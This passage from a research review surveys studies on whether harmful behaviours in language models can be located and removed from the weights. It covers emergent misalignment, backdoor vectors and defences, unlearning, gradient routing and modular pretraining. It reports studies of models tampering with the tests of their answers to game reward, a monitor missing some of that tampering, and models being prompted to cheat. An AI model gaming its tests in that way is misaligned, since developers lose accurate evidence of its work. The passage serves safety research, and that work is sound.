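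They infer that the skill depends on directions that no weighted sum of the two adapters can reach. The merging scores support this, but the geometry is harder to interpret. Retraining an adapter from a different random start can also produce a nearly orthogonal change, so a second joint oracle might have a large "missing part" relative to the first. Fully restoring the missing part also had to bring accuracy to 23.7%, because doing so recreates the joint oracle.

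In this case, merging did not approximate joint training well. If some dangerous abilities depend on joint training in the same way, combining adapters wouldn't create them. A developer also couldn't rely on merging to build a useful auditing skill from separate parts.

### Evidence of shared machinery

Nadaf looked inside the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, before any harmful fine-tuning, for a common cause of broad misbehavior. Nadaf ran the model on the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions, or subspace, for each of four subjects: code, medicine, finance and sports.

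The overlap between these subspaces averaged 0.51, compared with an expected 0.0008 for random subspaces. Similar subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.80, so high overlap is not unique to them. But about 82% of the reckless-versus-careful subspace lay outside the style subspace, which suggests that it captures more than tone.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing this subspace from its activations at every step:

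| Removed during fine-tuning | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% |
| The reckless-versus-careful subspace, from activations | 0.0% |
| A random subspace, from activations | 27.5% |

Adding the subspace to the original model's activations, with no harmful training, caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned. Together, these tests are strong evidence that the subspace helps cause the misbehavior.

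Nadaf also tried removing the subspace from the weight gradients, so that fine-tuning couldn't change certain matrices along those directions. With this restriction, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it. The two approaches trained different sets of matrices, so their results can't be compared exactly with each other. One likely reason the restriction didn't work is that other weight changes can still produce the same activations. Knowing where a behavior shows up in a model's activations therefore isn't enough to determine which weights to change to prevent it.

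The successful method also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behavior. On a scale from 0 to 1, its adherence to the bad advice fell from 0.902 to 0. Perhaps giving reckless advice about one subject relies on the same disposition as giving it about everything. But Nadaf scored narrow and broad behavior with the same alignment ratings, so any method that made answers safer in general would also lower the narrow score.

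Different harmful fine-tunes also seem to rely on some of the same components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one position in the text to another. For each copy, they inserted one head's output at a time into the original model and measured how far the original model's activations shifted toward those typical of misaligned answers.

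Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in all three copies, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18. Three sets of five drawn at random from the 368 candidates in each ranking would almost never share three heads. The real chance of this overlap is higher, because heads just before the layer where the researchers measured the shift may rank well after any fine-tuning.

They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model as the copy wrote its answers. For comparison, they replaced random heads from the same layers:

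| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contributed, especially in the finance and sports copies, but much misalignment remained. Outputs from the three shared heads also partly worked in other copies, where they restored on average between 59% and 119% of the heads' effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

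These figures come from nine prompts and one training run per subject, all on the same small base model. The heads may only pass on a signal that changed earlier in the network, so the experiment doesn't show that the harmful training is stored in them.

The models' behavior also suggests that different kinds of misalignment have something in common. Askin and colleagues trained separate models on harmful examples from 12 combinations of subject (medicine, finance or sports) and task (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing or summarizing). The misbehavior spread more easily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. For example, a model that learned to tutor badly in medicine was more likely to tutor badly in finance than to give bad medical advice. Later training on good examples from almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero, whichever combination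 had caused it. If models stored each harmful behavior separately, good examples about sports should have done little to correct bad behavior in medicine.

### How far the narrow harm can be separated

A model can sometimes learn a narrow harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training on insecure code and looked for the last copy that was not significantly less aligned than its secure-code counterpart. On average, that copy had learned 93% of the harmful coding task. When the models were trained on medical advice, broad misalignment appeared after they had learned only 39% of the task, and stopping early never preserved 90% of the task without broad misalignment.

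Even in the coding case, the separation may be incomplete. Prompts designed to bring out misbehavior made the early-stopped Qwen3 behave much like the fully trained one, though this didn't happen with DeepSeek. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different training schedules and found no clearly better-aligned model with an equally low training loss. This finding can be consistent with early stopping if a model learns to write insecure code long before its loss stops falling.

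More direct evidence of separation comes from changing the base model before fine-tuning it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each weight contributed to a misaligned model's harmful answers by multiplying the weight by the slope of the loss. They set the most important weights to zero in the base model, except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and then fine-tuned it on harmful advice.

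The altered models still learned the narrow harmful behavior but showed less broad misalignment. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size did not have this effect. In most cases, removing weights chosen using one subject, such as medicine, also reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on another, such as finance. The tests used models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models mostly kept their general abilities, though one 14-billion-parameter model became much worse at coding.

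This is better evidence than the dilution experiment that narrow and broad harm can be separated, because the narrow behavior had a chance to develop fully. It also suggests that the broad misbehavior has a shared cause across subjects, since weights chosen using financial advice protected a model trained on medical advice. Orgad and colleagues reduced the broad effect without removing it, and they intervened before the harmful training, so their result doesn't show that a developer could remove the misbehavior afterward.

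Other evidence also suggests that harmful and useful changes don't separate cleanly. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the main directions of weight changes from harmful, useful and safety training, and found the most overlap between the harmful and useful changes. A small number of individual weights could still matter mostly for harm, and Orgad and colleagues looked for such weights.

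The merging experiments can't show whether larger models separate these behaviors better. Zhou and Rodolà merged only LoRA adapters, not fully fine-tuned models, and their two misaligned base models came from different families. No published study appears to have merged misaligned models at several sizes of one family.

The closest evidence comes from Orgad and colleagues, who tested models' ability to answer harmful requests and found it largely distinct from emergent misalignment. In Qwen2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters, they couldn't remove this ability without damaging general knowledge. At 7 billion they could, but with significant side effects, and at 14 and 32 billion the side effects were small. This is some of the best evidence that larger models keep a harmful ability separate from useful ones. But alignment training also increased the separation in models of the same size, so the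 trend could partly reflect how well that training worked in each model. They also report that different kinds of harm overlap more as models grow, so changing one is more likely to affect the others.

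## Removing a learned behavior from the weights: backdoors and deliberate localization

Deleting a behavior tests separate storage more strictly than merging does. A merged model can keep its experts' skills without storing them separately, either because fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly or because the base model was already good. If a behavior is stored separately, deleting the part of the weights that holds it should remove the behavior and leave other skills intact, and brief retraining should not bring the behavior back.

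The retraining check matters because a model can stop showing a behavior while its weights still hold most of what produced it. Any model can learn the behavior eventually, so the edited model should be compared with one that never learned it. If the edited model learns it much faster, some of what produced the behavior is still in the weights.

Removing a behavior from the weights is an informative test only when the model learned that behavior along with other things, because if it learned the behavior alone, subtracting the saved task vector just restores the earlier model.

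### Backdoor vectors

A backdoor ought to be an easy case, because it is meant to affect only inputs that contain its trigger. To isolate one in the weights, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, fine-tuned CLIP image classifiers on the same task with and without a backdoor and took the difference:

backdoor vector = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

Adding more of this vector to a clean expert made the attack succeed far more often, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed stable. The backdoor's effect was therefore largely confined to images containing its trigger.

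The vectors of different backdoors resembled one another, with cosine similarities of 0.39 to 0.47 when the triggers were simple fixed patterns and 0.60 to 0.72 when the triggers exploited weaknesses already in the base model. Pawlak and colleagues infer that backdoors have a common structure.

These cosines are hard to interpret, because each backdoor vector is a difference between two models. Suppose that all the experts' task vectors have length 1 and a cosine of q with one another. Subtracting two clean experts, c₁ and c₂, from the same backdoored expert, b, gives

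(b − c₁) · (b − c₂) = 1 − q − q + q = 1 − q

‖b − c₁‖² = ‖b − c₂‖² = 2 − 2q

The cosine is then exactly 0.5, even if the backdoor left no trace in the weights. Sharing the clean expert has the same effect, while two vectors with no expert in common would have a cosine of 0. Elsewhere, the researchers build several backdoor vectors from one backdoored expert, but they don't specify whether the vectors in their table of cosines share a model.

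The better evidence of overlap comes from behavior. Adding one backdoor's vector made other backdoors more effective, especially when the triggers differed only in their position or in the random seed used to make them. The effect was weaker when the backdoors had different target labels or tasks. If each backdoor were stored separately, adding one should not have affected the others.

This overlap suggested a defense in which a developer who suspects a hidden backdoor deliberately trains a simple one, computes its vector and subtracts that vector from the merged model. The table shows how often triggered images received the attacker's label after one backdoored expert was averaged with nine clean ones. CIFAR100 and ImageNet100 are image datasets.

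| | ViT-B/32, CIFAR100 | ViT-B/32, ImageNet100 | ViT-L/14, CIFAR100 | ViT-L/14, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 27.3% | 84.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| After subtraction | 11.1% | 50.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Stronger attack, no defense | 97.2% | 100.0% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

In ViT-B/32, subtraction lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one point and cut the attack's success by 40% to 60%, which is useful but doesn't fully remove the backdoor. Against the stronger attack on ImageNet100, it hardly helped ViT-B/32, though it lowered the attack's success rate in ViT-L/14 from 94.1% to 56.8%. The tables compare the defense only with no defense, so they don't show whether subtracting an unrelated vector of the same length would have worked as well.

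The larger model looks much more resistant, and Pawlak and colleagues suspect this is mainly because it processes images in smaller patches. The 22-pixel-wide trigger fits inside one of ViT-B/32's 32-pixel patches, but not inside one of ViT-L/14's 14-pixel patches. The difference may therefore have little to do with model size.

In ViT-B/32, averaging a backdoored expert with nine clean ones reduced the success of simple fixed-pattern backdoors to 0.3% or less, so they hardly needed another defense. Benign adapters dilute a misaligned one in much the same way. The other kind of trigger often worked even in merges made entirely of clean experts, because it exploits a weakness in the base model. Subtracting a backdoor vector can't be relied on to remove that weakness, because fine-tuning didn't create it.

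Pawlak and colleagues also cite Arora and colleagues (2024), who found that merging several backdoored models can sometimes cancel their backdoors. Pawlak and colleagues experimented only on image models and leave open whether their results extend to language models.

Subtracting weights can also damage ordinary skills. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, attribute this to the difficulty of disentangling the weights behind a backdoor from those that clean tasks need. They instead train an extra expert to resist inputs that imitate the effect of an unknown trigger, and mix it in:

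merged = θ₀ + (1 − α)τ_merged + ατ_defense

They train this expert so that every mixture on the path from the backdoored model to the defensive one should resist the backdoor. To avoid building all those mixtures, they rely on the finding by Zhou, Chen and colleagues that mixing two models' weights approximately mixes their features. They prove that the error of this approximation is at most

α(1 − α) · C · ‖δ‖² / 2

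where δ is the difference between the two models' weights and C limits the curvature between them. The limit is largest for an equal mix and about a third as large when α is 0.1.

They report that the method strongly suppresses backdoors with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. It dilutes the merged change and adds a new behavior that counteracts the old one. Because it never locates the backdoor, its success doesn't show that the backdoor was stored separately.

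### Facts stored in known weights

When an attempt to remove a behavior fails, the behavior may have been spread through the network, or it may have been stored in a compartment that nobody found. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) distinguished these possibilities by building language models in which they knew where certain facts were stored. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Training on a group's details could change only the random 5% of eligible weights assigned to that group, while training on ordinary text could change any weight.

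They then tried to make the models forget three of the groups. To measure whether a method changed the right weights, they calculated the probability that a random weight assigned to those groups would rank above a random weight outside them. This probability is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

For email addresses in the smaller model, the best standard method, SimNPO, suppressed the facts almost as well as a simple method restricted to the weights that stored them. But SimNPO scored only 0.515 for location, because its changes barely distinguished those weights from the rest. The simple method scored 0.915, as expected given its restriction. A method can therefore make a model appear to forget facts without targeting the weights that store them.

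The researchers next retrained the models briefly on other people's details and prompted them 200 times to see which forgotten people's details came back. A large share of the email addresses came back with two methods that first guess where a fact is stored. SimNPO leaked fewer, and the informed method leaked the fewest. SimNPO and the informed method were equally resistant for phone and driver's license numbers, so knowing the location wasn't always an advantage.

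These facts were deliberately stored in a separate part of the weights, and standard methods still failed to target that part. Failed removal is therefore weak evidence against separate storage. But separate storage is not much use for safety if nobody can find the part of the weights involved.

### Sending chosen data to chosen weights

Gradient routing avoids the search by deciding where a behavior will be stored before the model learns it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that works as follows:

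1. Reserve a small part of every layer as the compartment. In one experiment this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units.
2. For examples labeled as the unwanted subject, run the whole network and compute every gradient, then set the gradients outside the compartment to zero. Only the compartment learns from these examples.
3. For examples labeled as safe, switch the compartment off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
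4. For unlabeled examples, train all the weights normally.
5. After training, set the compartment's weights to zero.

Unlabeled examples of the unwanted subject could teach it to the rest of the network. Cloud and colleagues propose that the compartment absorbs much of this learning. The training signal for the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. In an invented example, if the compartment raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the signal falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so training should change the other weights much less.

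Absorption can also make the compartment's boundary less precise. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one internal dimension of a 303-million-parameter model, words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension. This helps when labels are incomplete, but a compartment may also absorb things the developer wanted to keep.

In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, they routed 20 words related to virology to a small set of units. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by even more, 1.94, on general text. They then repaired the model by training it briefly on general text, and retrained it on two virology examples. The loss was still 0.18 higher than before deletion on virology text but only 0.03 higher on general text, so the separation was real, although the model needed the repair before it was usable.

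Shilov and colleagues used their version to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They then retrained the model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model:

| How biology was removed | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
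| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 350 | 92 million |

By this measure, deleting the compartment worked about as well as never showing the model the biology articles. But the routed model was worse at general text, by about as much as if it had received 5% less training. This weakness explains some of its resistance to relearning. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training a filtered model early so that its general loss matched the routed model's, the two performed alike in the later stages of retraining.

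### Separation at different model sizes

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much unlabeled data leaks into the rest of the network. They trained models on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and left some of the Spanish unlabeled. Leakage is

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabeled Spanish tokens)

In one 64-million-parameter model, 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens had the effect of only 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. Larger models leaked less, as we would expect if size helped separation. But the models had only 8 million to 64 million parameters, so the largest was a thousandth the size of the largest PaLM-2 model in the merging experiments. The larger models also trained on more text, so their compartments had more labeled examples to learn from.

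*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method, GRAM, at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM gives each restricted subject its own removable module, and the subjects tested were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each model's score was the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a lower score on a removed subject means better removal.

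Deleting modules matched data filtering closely at every size. Scores on the removed subjects fell as the models grew, but they also fell in the filtered models, which had no compartment for those subjects and had never trained on them. The drop therefore doesn't show that larger models separate subjects better. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning general features of language, which they can get from other text, while larger models also learn facts specific to the subject, which they can't get from the filtered data.

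The trend with size is therefore not evidence that separation improves, but the close match with filtering shows that deliberate separation didn't become harder as models grew to 5 billion parameters.

Larger models also resisted retraining better, partly because the test was milder for them. Every model was retrained on about half a million tokens of each removed subject. By the paper's data proportions, that is about 22% of what an ordinary 50-million-parameter model saw of the subject in its original training, but 0.2% for a 5-billion-parameter model. The two largest sizes had one training run each, and the researchers didn't test whether the separation survives later instruction tuning.

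### What ordinary fine-tuning leaves separable

Roland and colleagues also trained a base model without the restricted subjects, then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each subject. Leaving out an adapter removed its subject about as well as deleting a GRAM module did. A developer can therefore fully remove a behavior added by ordinary fine-tuning if they trained it in a separate adapter and kept the adapter file.

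The adapters still interfered with each other. In 800-million-parameter models, performance fell on every subject when all four adapters were active, whereas GRAM's modules worked together without losing performance. One difference is that GRAM trains its modules and the shared network in the same run, sometimes switching on a random module during general training. Roland and colleagues can't yet clearly explain the advantage.

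Misbehavior is harder to isolate when a model learns it alongside a useful skill. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles where it could also earn reward by tampering with the test of its answer. A monitor caught one kind of tampering but missed others.

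The researchers added two adapters to the model, one to keep and one to delete. Answers that the monitor flagged updated only the disposable adapter, and the rest updated both. Separate programming problems trained the adapter they meant to keep on its own. The results were:

| Training method | Answers that tampered |
|---|---|
| Penalizing the tampering that the monitor caught | about 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22% |
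| Two adapters with routing, before deletion | up to 38% |
| Two adapters with routing, after deletion | nearly 0% |

The version without routing is a good control because it had the same adapters and the same deletion. Its ordinary updates left enough of the misbehavior in the remaining adapter for it to persist. The version with routing kept a gain of about 16 percentage points in honest solutions over the starting model after the deletion.

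Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on coding examples, half of which contained reward hacking. They labeled only a fifth of the hacking examples. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the routed model cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 80% for the version without routing. Before any of this training, the model cheated on about 30%.

The routed model therefore lost more than the new training had taught it, including some of its original willingness to follow such a prompt. This side effect may be welcome here, but the researchers note that ignoring instructions isn't always desirable. Without the prompt to cheat, most methods produced little cheating, and the version without routing solved more tasks. Each method had only one training run, and the experiments measured cheating right after deletion, not after retraining.

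Gradient routing needs labels during training, which is no help if a model has already learned something dangerous. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move existing knowledge into removable parts. Their method, REX, works on models that send each token to a few of many small sub-networks. It has four main steps:

1. Copy the sub-networks that hazardous text uses more than general text does, and weaken the originals.
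2. Let hazardous text update only the copies and general text update only the originals, while training the model to send each kind of text to the right place.
3. Delete the copies.
4. Apply a light dose of ordinary unlearning to what remains.

In a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, deletion lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed the general knowledge score by less than 3. The cleanup in the last step is needed because even training designed to move the hazardous knowledge leaves some of it in the original sub-networks and in shared weights that the transfer never changes.

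With REX, further fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised the hazardous-biology score from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best ordinary unlearning method, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. But REX reattaches the deleted parts during this fine-tuning and removes them again afterward. The result shows that a developer can continue training without restoring much of the hazardous knowledge. Retraining by an outsider would be a harder test, because the released model lacks the parts that would absorb what it learns.

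The models in these experiments are also small compared with the largest open ones, such as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1. None of these studies shows whether size itself helps. To find out, researchers would need to give several sizes of one model family the same misbehavior through ordinary fine-tuning, try to remove it, and then retrain each model in proportion to how much harmful data it first saw.
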